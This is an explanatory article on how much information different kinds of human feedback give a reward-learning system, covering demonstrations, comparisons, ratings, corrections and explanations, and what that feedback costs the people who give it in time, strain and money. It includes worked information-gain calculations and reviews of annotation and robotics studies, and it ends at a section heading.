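# How much different kinds of human feedback reveal, and what they cost the people who give them

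## The kinds of feedback and what makes an answer informative

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what people want from the feedback they give it. It exists because, for most real tasks, nobody can write the goal down precisely enough in advance. Engineers use it to teach robots how to move around people and to train the language models behind chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can give feedback by performing the task, choosing between two attempts, scoring an attempt, fixing it, or explaining a verdict in words. Choosing between two attempts dominates current practice, so much so that many people treat RLHF and learning from preferences as synonyms, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Whether comparing attempts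 is a good use of people's time depends on how much each kind of answer reveals and how much effort it takes to give.

### One wish in five forms

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk. The shortest path goes over its owner's laptop, and she would rather it didn't. Robotics researchers have used versions of this task for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), participants pushed an arm away from a laptop while it carried a cup. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a mug, a table, a laptop and a person, both in simulation and with a real arm. One complete run of the arm is called a *trajectory*.

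The owner can tell the robot what she wants in at least five ways. In a *demonstration* she performs the task as it should be done, for instance by guiding the arm around the laptop by hand. In a *comparison* the robot shows her two trajectories, one over the laptop and one around it, and she says which is better. In a *rating* she gives a single trajectory a score or a yes/no verdict. In a *correction* she improves what the robot is already doing, usually by pushing the arm sideways as it heads for the keyboard. In an *explanation*, which some researchers call a rationale, she gives the reason for a label. For example, after marking a trajectory as bad, she adds "it went over my laptop" or highlights the stretch where that happened.

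People can also give all five kinds of feedback on text. Someone training a chatbot can write the ideal reply, pick the better of two replies, score one, edit one, or mark the sentence that spoiled it.

### Why the learner infers a reward function

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it, which is called behavioural cloning. Most work on feedback instead assumes that the person has a *reward function* in mind, a rule that gives each behaviour a number for how good it is, and treats her answers as evidence about that rule. The program then plans the trajectory that scores highest under its estimate of the rule. Losey and colleagues use a weighted sum, θ · φ, where φ lists measurable features of the motion, such as the angle of the cup or its height above the table, and θ holds the weight the person puts on each. The robot can compute φ but has to learn θ. They also subtract a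 term for the force the person applies, since she would presumably like the robot to get things right without her help.

Learning a reward function is more useful than copying behaviour when something changes. If the laptop moves to the other side of the desk, a copied path around it is useless, but a learned weight on distance from the laptop still applies. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects the arm towards one table, and the arm then also moves closer to a second table that her correction didn't address. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the general point that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy unusable, while a reward function may only need extending to the new situations. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard name for inferring rewards from demonstrations.) Learning a reward function also makes it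 possible to use feedback that contains no behaviour to copy, such as a score of two out of ten, because scores, pushes and sentences can all be evidence about the reward.

Copying the demonstrated behaviour is sometimes better than inferring a reward from it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) advises asking whether the reward or the behaviour describes the task more compactly. A reward for planning a four-legged robot's footsteps carries over to new terrain, but in object handling the features a reward would need are often hard to extract from the scene. Inferred rewards also don't transfer automatically. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in the usual mathematical setting, demonstrations in one fixed environment are consistent with a whole family of rewards, and that this family depends on the environment.

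That ambiguity affects every kind of feedback. Hwang and colleagues note that if the owner leads the arm in a curve around the laptop once, she may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or do both, or she may just like curved paths. Corrections are ambiguous too. When someone drags the arm away from the laptop, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe, she also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and she could have meant any of these. The field recognised this problem early. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, then proposed ways to choose among them.

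Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in a reward function does not change what the robot does, so a learner loses nothing if it cannot tell the two versions apart. But "avoid the laptop" and "prefer curved paths" produce the same movements only until the laptop is moved. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat leftover ambiguity as a problem only if the remaining candidates lead to different outcomes in the intended use.

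Different questions remove different ambiguities. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the laptop while the robot replays the same motion, so that only the laptop can account for the edit. Language can also remove ambiguity. Hwang and colleagues argue that it specifies what matters, while demonstrations show how to act. But language is ambiguous too. If the person says only "stay away", the robot still has to work out whether she means the laptop, the table or herself.

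### Bits and choice sets

Comparing such different answers requires a common unit, usually the *bit*. A yes/no answer provides one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand, because it then rules out half the possibilities.

In the mug task, Hwang and colleagues describe a person's wishes with five features: the mug's distance from the table, the person, the person's face and the laptop, plus its tilt. The person may want more of each feature, want less of it, or not care about it, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where she cares about none of them. If all 242 are equally likely at the start, the learner needs log₂ 242, or about 7.9 bits, to identify the right one. A yes/no question that splits the candidates in half, answered with perfect reliability, reduces 242 to 121. A second reduces them to about 60, and after eight such questions one remains.

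Real questions rarely split the candidates so evenly. If the learner is already 90% sure that she will prefer the path around the laptop, hearing her say so tells it little, and the answer yields about 0.47 bits on average. This average fall in uncertainty, calculated before anyone has answered, is the question's expected information gain. For a comparison between two trajectories, it can never exceed one bit. A demonstration can yield more because the person picks one trajectory out of a great many, but in this example it could not yield more than 7.9 bits, which is all there is to learn.

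The most an answer can reveal therefore depends partly on what else she could have answered. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account of feedback on this idea. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a *choice set*, meaning all the answers the person could have given, whether listed or only implied. They also use a *grounding* to translate each possible answer into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot score a shove or a sentence directly. The table follows their scheme and takes its entry for numerical scores from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025).

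| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the answer stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The one she picked |
| Rating, as a score | Every score on the scale | The trajectory on show, with that score |
| Rating, as a verdict | Good or bad | If good, the trajectory on show; if bad, the one she had expected instead |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
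| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have performed | The one she performed |
| Explanation | Everything she could have said | All trajectories that fit her words |

The last row adapts their treatment of instructions. Instructions show why it matters what else a person could have said. A robot that never moves complies with "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A learner that takes her other options into account can therefore rule out that interpretation.

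In a comparison, the choice set is explicit, so the person and the learner both know what the options were. In a demonstration it is implicit, which Jeon and colleagues see as a trade-off. The person chooses from far more options than anyone could have shown her, but the learner has to guess what they were. Perhaps the owner took the long way around the laptop because the arm was too stiff to lift over the lamp. A learner that believes she could have gone over the lamp will conclude that she dislikes that route. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of mistake. It most affects the kinds of feedback that could reveal the most, because they leave the learner the most to guess.

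### Human error and the parameter β

People also slip. They misjudge a distance, click the wrong button or lose interest. The standard way to allow for this is the *noisy-rationality model*, also known as the Boltzmann model after the same formula in physics. It assumes that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

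Here C is the choice set, c is the answer the person gives, and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the answer stands for. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the best option approaches 100%. Suppose the path around the laptop is worth one point more to her than the path over it. The formula then gives her a 73% chance of choosing the better path when β = 1, and about 95% when β = 3.

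The learner applies the formula in reverse, raising the probability of every reward function that would have made her answer likely. Suppose it starts with equal probability on "she wants the laptop avoided" and "she wants short paths", and each reading favors its own path by one point. If she picks the path around the laptop, the learner assigns 95% probability to the first reading at β = 3, and 73% at β = 1. Her answer could provide at most one bit of information, and on average it provides about 0.72 bits at β = 3 and 0.16 at β = 1.

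Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from the assumption that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula is the one that adds no further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier work for mostly setting β to one or another fixed number for every kind of feedback. This is hard to defend if steering a robot arm is much more difficult than answering a comparison. They instead run a calibration round, in which they tell people what to aim for, collect their answers, and choose the β that makes those answers most probable. The goal has to be known because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so a careless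 person with strong preferences can look just like a careful one with weak preferences. The β that the learner assumes can also differ from the person's own. If a person answers at β = 1 and the learner assumes 3, then for two options whose rewards differ by 1, the learner will be 95% confident in answers that are wrong 27% of the time.

A deeper objection is that human error isn't random noise. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) find Boltzmann models too simple and want models that differ between people and change with context and time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds that if the model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it shouldn't be expected to recover the reward from what they do. In the work of Losey and colleagues, a simulated person who corrects a robot arm's height above the table also tends to pull it towards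 her own body, and repeating the correction does not cancel that out. The Boltzmann model still seems reasonable for comparing kinds of feedback, because it puts them all on one scale, but it is much weaker as a description of a person.

*Agreement* is how often different people, or the same person asked twice, give the same answer to the same query. It is easy to measure and gives a check on reliability that needs no model. For the one-point example above, the formula predicts that a person who has forgotten her first answer will repeat it 91% of the time at β = 3 and 61% at β = 1. Agreement is easy to misread, though, because two people can agree when they share a bias, or disagree when they want different things and neither has made a mistake.

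### What an answer could reveal, what it does reveal, and what it costs

A claim such as "demonstrations are more informative than comparisons" can mean several things. It may be about the most an answer could reveal if the person never erred, which depends on the choice set and on what the learner already knows. It may be about how much an answer reveals in practice, given people's mistakes and biases and a learner that may have the wrong choice set or the wrong β. Or it may be about how much an answer reveals for the effort it takes, in which case the claim also needs a measure of that effort, whether in minutes, strain, skill or money.

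The kind of feedback that reveals more per answer can reveal less per minute or per dollar. In an invented example, a demonstration yields three bits and takes a minute, while a comparison yields 0.7 bits and takes ten seconds. The demonstration reveals over four times as much per answer, but the comparison reveals about 40% more per minute. If the demonstration requires a surgeon and anyone can make the comparison, the comparison's advantage per dollar is even larger.

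Metz and colleagues list informativeness as a separate quality of feedback from precision (whether people answer the same way when asked again), bias, and ease, which covers mental effort and time. They guess that comparisons of observed behaviour are the most consistent kind of feedback and demonstrations from scratch the least, since a demonstrator has so many ways to proceed. Jeon and colleagues choose the next question by how much information they expect it to give, and remark only that burdens such as human time could easily be added to the formula. That is true, but someone would still have to measure those burdens.

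### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory gives upper limits on what feedback can reveal. Given a choice set and a β, researchers can calculate how many bits an answer carries, or which reward functions no amount of data will separate, but not how long people take to answer. Simulations add a learner that asks many questions in a row. Because the researcher wrote the true reward, the learner's error can be measured exactly. However, the simulated person usually follows the noisy-rationality formula, so simulations tend to overstate how well methods that assume it perform.

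Timed experiments provide the missing response times, as well as repeated answers that can be used to compute agreement. User studies with robots also measure physical effort and frustration, but they usually have few participants, who are often told what to want. In the laptop study, Losey and colleagues chose the correct behaviour themselves and showed it to ten people, all with technical backgrounds. This made errors measurable, but it also meant the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted.

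Annotation campaigns for text are larger than robot studies, and they pay their annotators. But the true reward is unknown, so researchers usually have to measure agreement between annotators instead of accuracy, and agreement becomes a worse proxy as the material gets harder to judge. This is why records of people judging the outputs of strong AI systems matter most. Metz and colleagues list a bias towards long or expert-sounding answers among the known faults of human feedback, and two judges who share that bias can agree even when both are wrong.

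## Measuring human effort in answers, minutes, strain and money

Most researchers measure effort by counting answers. If one method learns what someone wants from 20 comparisons and another needs 40, they call the first twice as efficient. The count is easy to collect, and in a simulation it is often the only measure available, because a simulated person takes no time and never gets tired. But it treats every answer as the same amount of effort, which favours methods that ask a few hard questions. It also favours demonstrations over comparisons, since a demonstration counts as one answer however long it takes.

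### Fewer labels can take longer

Some of the clearest evidence that counting answers is a misleading way to measure effort comes from text labelling. In *active learning*, a program reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples a person should label next, usually those it predicts with the least confidence. According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), most studies assume that every label takes the same effort, even though the method tends to pick difficult and ambiguous examples that may take more work.

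In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012) start with a typical success for active learning. A program that reads handwritten digits needed 2,020 labelled images to reach 96% accuracy when it chose the ones it was least confident about, and 4,020 when it chose at random. They then simulated a text task, marking the names of people, places and organisations. Active learning had a large advantage when they counted sentences but a much smaller one when they counted words, because most of the selection methods favoured long sentences.

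Word counts can also be a misleading measure of effort. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed two linguists as they labelled morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in the Mayan language Uspanteko. One had worked extensively on Uspanteko, while the other was new to it and used a dictionary. Each labelled clauses in their original order, clauses picked at random, and clauses for which a labelling program's predictions were uncertain, with and without the program's suggested labels.

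The expert averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme and the non-expert 8.0. When effort was measured by the number of morphemes labeled, the non-expert's labels for random clauses with suggestions seemed to train the program better than the expert's labels for uncertain clauses without suggestions. The expert was clearly ahead when effort was measured in seconds.

The benefit of active learning also depended on who was labelling. When the linguists saw the program's suggestions, choosing uncertain clauses instead of random ones cut the program's errors by about 4% for the expert but raised them by about 9% for the non-expert, for the same labelling time. Baldridge and Palmer suggest that uncertain clauses take longer or are easier to get wrong, especially if the annotator trusts suggestions in which the program has low confidence. Without suggestions, choosing uncertain clauses helped both linguists.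 The experiment had only one person at each skill level, so it can't show how experts and novices differ in general, but it does show that needing fewer labels doesn't necessarily save time.

Clancy and colleagues go further and conclude that the savings from active learning vanish once the real effort of annotation is counted, so they left it out of their own labelling software. However, their conclusion rests on simulations that used a stand-in for effort, and they never timed people while active learning chose the text. They also describe an experiment that did time people, by Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008). Settles and colleagues predicted how long each example would take to label and favoured those expected to bring the most improvement per unit of time. On one set of texts, the predicted times correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, but the method still saved no time when people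 used it.

Other results are more favourable. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, reached 96.5% accuracy in labelling English text with 77% fewer hours than random selection, though they estimated the hours with a model of annotation time. Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *Annotation Time Stamps*, found that active learning beat random selection whether they counted words or time, but by less when they counted time. It seems reasonable to expect savings to shrink when measured in hours, but the amount depends on the task and the annotator, so it cannot be calculated from the number of labels alone.

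### Seconds per answer and minutes per session

Software can record how long each answer takes, so researchers don't have to assume that every answer takes the same effort. But the time per answer leaves out instructions, breaks and waiting for the program to update, and it favours feedback that comes in small pieces. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), participants designed signals for a robot with two interfaces. One asked them queries, which took an average of 27 seconds each to answer. The other let them search through possible behaviours and try out the promising ones, which took 9 seconds each. But participants answered about 15 queries and tried about 73 behaviours, so the search sessions took 58% longer overall (654 seconds compared with 415).

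Total session time is the better measure of what the participant gave up, but it depends on when the session ends. If people keep exploring because they enjoy it or want a better result, a longer session doesn't mean the interface failed. Comparing session times is a fair test of efficiency only if the sessions end with equally good results. Session time also leaves out other people's work. *FOCAL* (2023), a collection of labelled videos, counts the time spent checking labels as well as making them.

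The time a comparison takes also varies. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), participants made 40 comparisons of vibration patterns in 763 seconds, or about 19 seconds each, including replays. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), people with paralysis compared ways a robot could behave around them, taking about 44 seconds per comparison. The time per comparison measured for one set can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more for another.

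### Strain

A minute spent pushing a robot arm can be more demanding than a minute spent clicking, and timing the tasks doesn't capture that difference. To measure it, researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland introduced in 1988 and that engineers first used in aviation. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, the effort it took, how frustrated they felt, and how well they think they did.

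In the original version, each person also says, for each of the 15 pairs of these items, which matters more to their idea of workload. The researchers use these choices to weight the ratings. Many studies skip this step and take a plain average, known as Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 29 studies that tried both and found the plain average more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), an online comparison of versions, favours the full questionnaire, finding that it gave more insight for a reasonable amount of extra work.

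People's ratings depend on what they have just done and on how they use the scale, and Hart saw no agreed score above which workload is too high. Researchers also change the questionnaire. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* reports a low average workload of 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. The same number would be near the middle of the 1 to 7 scale in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which uses five items. Scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing kinds of feedback within one study.

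Even within one study, an overall workload score can hide a large difference in one kind of strain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who answered comparisons with a separate group of 12 who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a gap that could easily be chance with groups this small (p = 0.2). Because the overall score averages six items, a difference of 28 points in physical demand moves it by less than five. For someone with a bad shoulder, the physical score matters most. Someone who finds remote control confusing may find it easier to guide the arm, since *DexDirect* (2026) found that guiding replaces mental effort with physical effort.

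Strain can also vary when the number of answers stays the same. Merker and colleagues found that people reported less workload over the same 20 comparisons if the robot first told them which feature of the task it was unsure about. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods for choosing the comparisons, and the median workload scores for the three methods were 1.83, 2.33 and 2.67.

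Researchers can also give people a second, simple task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and measure their reaction time. Slower reactions suggest that the main task leaves them less attention to spare. This method doesn't rely on people's own reports of effort, and its results don't always match those reports. But it is a poor measure of physical strain or frustration, and the second task is itself extra work. It also tends to favour feedback that leaves the hands free, because someone holding a robot arm may be slow to reach the button even if she has attention to spare.

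Fatigue is hard to measure because it builds up. Hart notes that watching for rare events looks undemanding but can be extremely taxing because it is boring. Similarly, the two-hundredth comparison may tire a person more than the second. Averages over a short session miss this, so they make repetitive kinds of feedback look less tiring than they are.

Shankar and colleagues showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal, then asked for their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds, yet people rated them as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 answers, but participants gave only about 41 before reaching the 30-minute limit that the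 researchers had set to prevent extreme fatigue.

The study put comparisons at a disadvantage by asking for every possible pair instead of picking the most informative ones. The researchers also didn't compare the robot behaviour that each method produced, so the results measure the burden on participants but not how useful their answers were. The study also suggests that strain from one kind of feedback can carry over to the next. One participant who had just finished the comparisons was badly fatigued, and gave high effort and frustration ratings to the comments that came next.

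### Wages and set-up

Converting time to money makes it comparable across people. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes the usual calculation, which multiplies the expected time for an answer by the annotator's rate of pay. When the two linguists labelled clauses in order and without suggestions, their labels trained the program about equally well per morpheme, but the expert worked nearly twice as fast. She is therefore the cheaper choice for that work unless her rate of pay is more than about 1.95 times the other linguist's.

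Clancy and colleagues note that crowd workers may earn a fixed amount per sentence or document, whereas specialists usually earn an hourly wage. If an employer pays per sentence, counting sentences gives the right cost for the employer, but annotators get no extra pay for the additional time that hard sentences take. A low wage bill can therefore mean that the feedback is easy to give, or that the people giving it have little bargaining power. Many people who teach robots, such as patients or the owner of a household robot, aren't paid, so measuring effort by wages counts theirs as zero.

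All these measures usually leave out the work done before the first useful answer. In a timed experiment by Clancy and colleagues, eight participants spent 30 minutes in training and then 70 minutes labelling. Training made up 30% of their time in that session, but would have been under 1% if they had gone on to label for 70 hours. Each participant also had an instructor throughout. Setting up a robot to record demonstrations, or writing software that picks the next question, is also work of this kind. Such feedback therefore appears to take more effort in short studies that include set-up than in studies that leave it out.

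### Dividing information by cost

The basic rule for choosing the next question is to divide each question's expected information gain by the effort it requires, then ask the one with the highest result. Some simulations use effort values that the researchers assign, as in INQUIRE, a method that chooses among several kinds of query. The rule works if the effort can be counted separately for each answer. When there is also set-up work, the better choice also depends on how much information the learner will need in total.

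Consider an invented example. Demonstrations need 30 minutes of set-up and then take 2 minutes each. Comparisons need 2 minutes of set-up and take 15 seconds each. One demonstration reveals as much as ten comparisons. After set-up, a demonstration provides one comparison's worth of information every 12 seconds, which is slightly faster than the comparisons themselves. But demonstrations start 28 minutes behind and catch up by only 3 seconds per comparison's worth, so they need 560 comparisons' worth to draw level:

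N = (S_d − S_c) / (t_c − t_d / k) = (30 − 2) / (0.25 − 2/10) = 560

Here S_d and S_c are the set-up times in minutes for demonstrations and comparisons, t_d and t_c are the times per answer, and k is the number of comparisons that one demonstration is worth.

| Information needed, in comparisons | Time using comparisons | Time using demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 minutes | 50 minutes |
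| 560 | 142 minutes | 142 minutes |
| 1,000 | 252 minutes | 230 minutes |

Demonstrations take less total time than comparisons only when more than 560 comparisons' worth of feedback is needed. This break-even point is very sensitive to the assumed value of k, the number of comparisons that one demonstration is worth. If k is 20, it falls to about 187. If k is only eight, both kinds of feedback take 15 seconds per comparison's worth, so demonstrations never make up for their set-up time. The calculation therefore needs a good estimate of k, which is usually its least certain number.

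The example also assumes that information keeps adding up, which is true only while there is something left to learn. In the mug task, eight ideal comparisons would be enough. At the example's pace, they would take four minutes, when someone preparing a demonstration would still have 26 minutes of set-up left. Spending time on set-up makes more sense if the same equipment will serve many tasks or many people.

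A learner that always picks the answer with the most information per minute will choose the wrong kind of feedback for large jobs. The first demonstration takes 32 minutes, including set-up, while ten comparisons provide the same information in four and a half. The learner would therefore choose comparisons every time, even if it needed 1,000 of them. It has to plan for the whole job to find that demonstrations are worth setting up.

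### Which unit suits which decision

Money is the natural unit for a paid annotation campaign. The organiser can add up the cost of annotators' time, training, checking and software, and can usually hire more people if the work takes too long. The main danger is using a price per answer from easier material.

For a patient, fatigue matters more than money or time, and it makes more sense to treat it as a limit on how much feedback she can give than to divide the information gained by it. At the pace Shankar and colleagues recorded, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. If the patient has to stop after 41, it matters little how much the full set would have revealed. It is therefore more useful to compare kinds of feedback by how much each reveals before she is too tired to continue, and the result may be different on a bad day.

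Where experts are scarce, effort should be measured in expert hours. Baldridge and Palmer point out that there are few trained linguists for the many languages that are dying out. If the only specialist has 20 hours, it hardly matters that a non-expert takes twice as long per morpheme, provided his work doesn't use her time. Their results suggest giving the specialist the clauses the program is unsure about, without the program's label suggestions, which helped their expert very little. The non-expert could label random clauses with suggestions. But their non-expert was less consistent, giving the same label to 82% of morphemes in clauses he saw twice, compared with 88% for the expert. If the specialist has to check the non-expert's labels, that time counts toward her 20 hours.

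## Theory: how much one answer reveals

The break-even calculation relied on an assumption about how many comparisons one demonstration is worth. The noisy-rationality model lets researchers calculate that number from what the learner already believes, the person's options, and β. Researchers often know the first two, at least roughly, but they rarely know β, and its value can determine which kind of feedback is better.

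### Four routes past the laptop

Suppose the arm can carry the mug by four routes: left of the laptop, right of it, high above it or low above it. The owner's favourite route is worth one point to her, and the other three are worth nothing. The learner starts by giving each route a 25% chance of being the favourite, so it has two bits to learn.

First she demonstrates a route, choosing among all four with β = 2. Under the formula, she has an e² / (e² + 3) = 71% chance of showing her favourite and about a 10% chance of showing each of the others. If she shows the left route, the learner raises its probability that left is her favourite to 71% and lowers the others to about 10% each. That leaves 1.32 bits of uncertainty, so the demonstration yields 0.68 bits.

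Suppose she compares the left and right routes instead. If one of them is her favourite, she picks it 88% of the time. If her favourite is the high or low route, neither option appeals to her and she picks at random. After she picks left, the learner's probabilities are 44% for left, 6% for right and still 25% for each of the other two. The comparison yields 0.24 bits of information.

A correction can reveal an amount in between. Suppose the arm is taking the low route and is too heavy for her to lift. She can leave it there, push it left or push it right, and her answer from these three options yields 0.47 bits.

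The general formula follows from the definition of information gain. An answer c changes the learner's probability for a reward function r from P(r) to P(r | c), and the expected fall in uncertainty is the average of log₂ [P(r | c) / P(r)]. By Bayes' rule, that ratio equals P(c | r, C) / P(c | C), which gives:

I = Σ_r P(r) Σ_c P(c | r, C) · log₂ [P(c | r, C) / P(c | C)]

Here P(c | C) is the chance of answer c, averaged over all the reward functions the learner still considers possible. The learner can compute the right-hand side from its current beliefs and the noisy-rationality formula, so it can score a question before asking it. In realistic settings there are too many possible reward functions to list, so programs usually average over a random sample.

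The same quantity can be written as a difference between two uncertainties, with H for uncertainty in bits:

I = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

The first term is how unsure the learner is about the person's answer. The second is how unsure the learner would still be if it knew exactly what she wanted. For the comparison of left and right, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.76 bits.

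### Ceilings, and why answers fall short of them

The first term can't exceed log₂ of the number of possible answers, so a comparison can reveal at most one bit. A ranking of N items has N! possible orders, so it can reveal at most log₂ N! bits, or about 21.8 bits for ten items. There are 4²⁰ possible demonstrations of 20 steps with four possible moves at each step, so one demonstration can reveal at most 40 bits. An answer also can't reveal more than there is to learn, which is two bits in the mug example.

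| Answer | Options | Ceiling in bits | If she never errs | At β = 2 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two routes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Correction among three routes | 3 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Demonstration | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Ranking of all four routes | 24 | 4.58 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The ranking row assumes that she picks the best route, then the best of the rest, and so on, using the same formula each time. A ranking can't reveal most of its 4.58 bits because three of the four routes are worth the same to her, so the order of those three is noise. The comparison loses half its ceiling even if she never makes a mistake, because half the time the learner asks about two routes that are worth the same to her. Mistakes remove more information than one might expect. At β = 2, she still demonstrates the right route 71% of the time, but two-thirds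 of the information is lost.

At β = 2, a demonstration reveals about 2.9 times as much as a comparison. If the comparison takes ten seconds, the demonstration reveals more per minute only if it takes less than about 29 seconds. That limit would be 40 seconds for someone who never errs and about 21 seconds for someone more error-prone, with β = 1. Demonstrations have less of an advantage with error-prone people, even if those people are just as error-prone when they compare.

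These figures are for the first question only, and comparisons reveal more once the learner knows something. If the owner picks left over right, the best next question compares left with an untried route and yields 0.31 bits, up from 0.24 for the first. Two comparisons yield 0.55 bits in total and three yield 0.89, so a demonstration reveals more than two comparisons but less than three. With unlimited answers, the ranking of feedback types can reverse.

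Ratings don't fit this scheme well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* maps every score a person could give to the same trajectory, the one being rated. Under the noisy-rationality formula, the probability of a score depends only on that trajectory's reward, so every score is equally likely whatever the person wants, and a rating would carry no information. To learn anything from a score, the researcher has to add an assumption about how scores rise with reward. A rating on a five-point scale can carry at most 2.3 bits, and how much it does carry depends on that assumption.

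The formula seems too pessimistic about verbal instructions. Jeon and colleagues score an instruction by the average reward of all the trajectories that fit it. Suppose the owner can say only "go around" or "go over", and her favourite is the left route. "Go around" scores half a point, because it also covers the right route. At β = 2, the formula predicts that she will say the wrong thing 27% of the time, and the instruction yields only 0.16 bits. But someone who wants the mug to go left of the laptop is unlikely to say "go over" a quarter of the time, even if "go around" is vague.

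### Letting the learner pick the kind of feedback

Once every kind of feedback has a value in bits, the learner can compare them directly. Jeon and colleagues propose that, before each question, the learner calculate the expected information gain of every available type and ask for the type with the highest value. In the mug example, a learner choosing only among comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, with β = 2 for all three, would ask for a demonstration first. INQUIRE later applied a version of this rule to several kinds of query.

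Jeon and colleagues tried the idea with simulated people in 25-by-25 grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours along a path. The learner could use only demonstrations, only comparisons, or choose between them. When it could choose, it picked demonstrations early on, when it had little information, and comparisons later to settle the details. This mixture left fewer candidate rewards than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Other researchers had already been combining the two this way by hand, in motion planning and in Atari games.

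The experiment supports the order less strongly than it seems to, because the simulated people never made mistakes. Each answer ruled out every reward function that disagreed with it, which is equivalent to an infinite β, where demonstrations have their largest advantage. The learner also chose the question that would leave the smallest set of candidates, instead of calculating information gain. It scored a comparison by the worse of its two possible answers but a demonstration by its average result, which favors demonstrations somewhat.

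### Questions that people can answer

A question that looks useful can be almost impossible to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split the possibilities in half, it asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would give it one full bit of information, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

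Suppose she loses one point for every metre per second away from her ideal speed, and β = 1. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 then yields about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 splits the possibilities at the same place but yields about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. The first term of the formula is one bit in both cases, because the learner is equally unsure of her answer. The second term differs because she is nearly guessing when she chooses between 4.9 and 5.1, but is usually confident when she chooses between 2.5 and 7.5.

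Volume removal, a popular way of choosing questions at the time, accounted only for the first kind of uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering two identical trajectories is optimal under this method, since both answers are equally likely. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on a more useful one. Under information gain, the same question scores zero, the lowest possible score.

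They tested both methods on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 watching a real Fetch robot. In each task, every participant answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The information-gain method wasn't explicitly designed to make questions easy, but under the noisy-rationality model, a question that people find hard also gives the learner little information.

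Letting people say that two options are about equal also makes their answers more informative. In the comparison of left and right, half of the possible owners have no preference, and forcing them to choose adds noise. The comparison yields 0.31 bits instead of 0.24 with the formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for this third answer and their setting for how large a difference people notice. Saying "about equal" takes hardly any more effort than choosing a side.

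The information gain formula accounts for a question's difficulty only when it comes from two options being close in reward. Two long videos may differ greatly in reward and still be tiring to watch, and a participant may be sure of her answer only after replaying both. The calculation has to count that effort against the question.

### Demonstrations first

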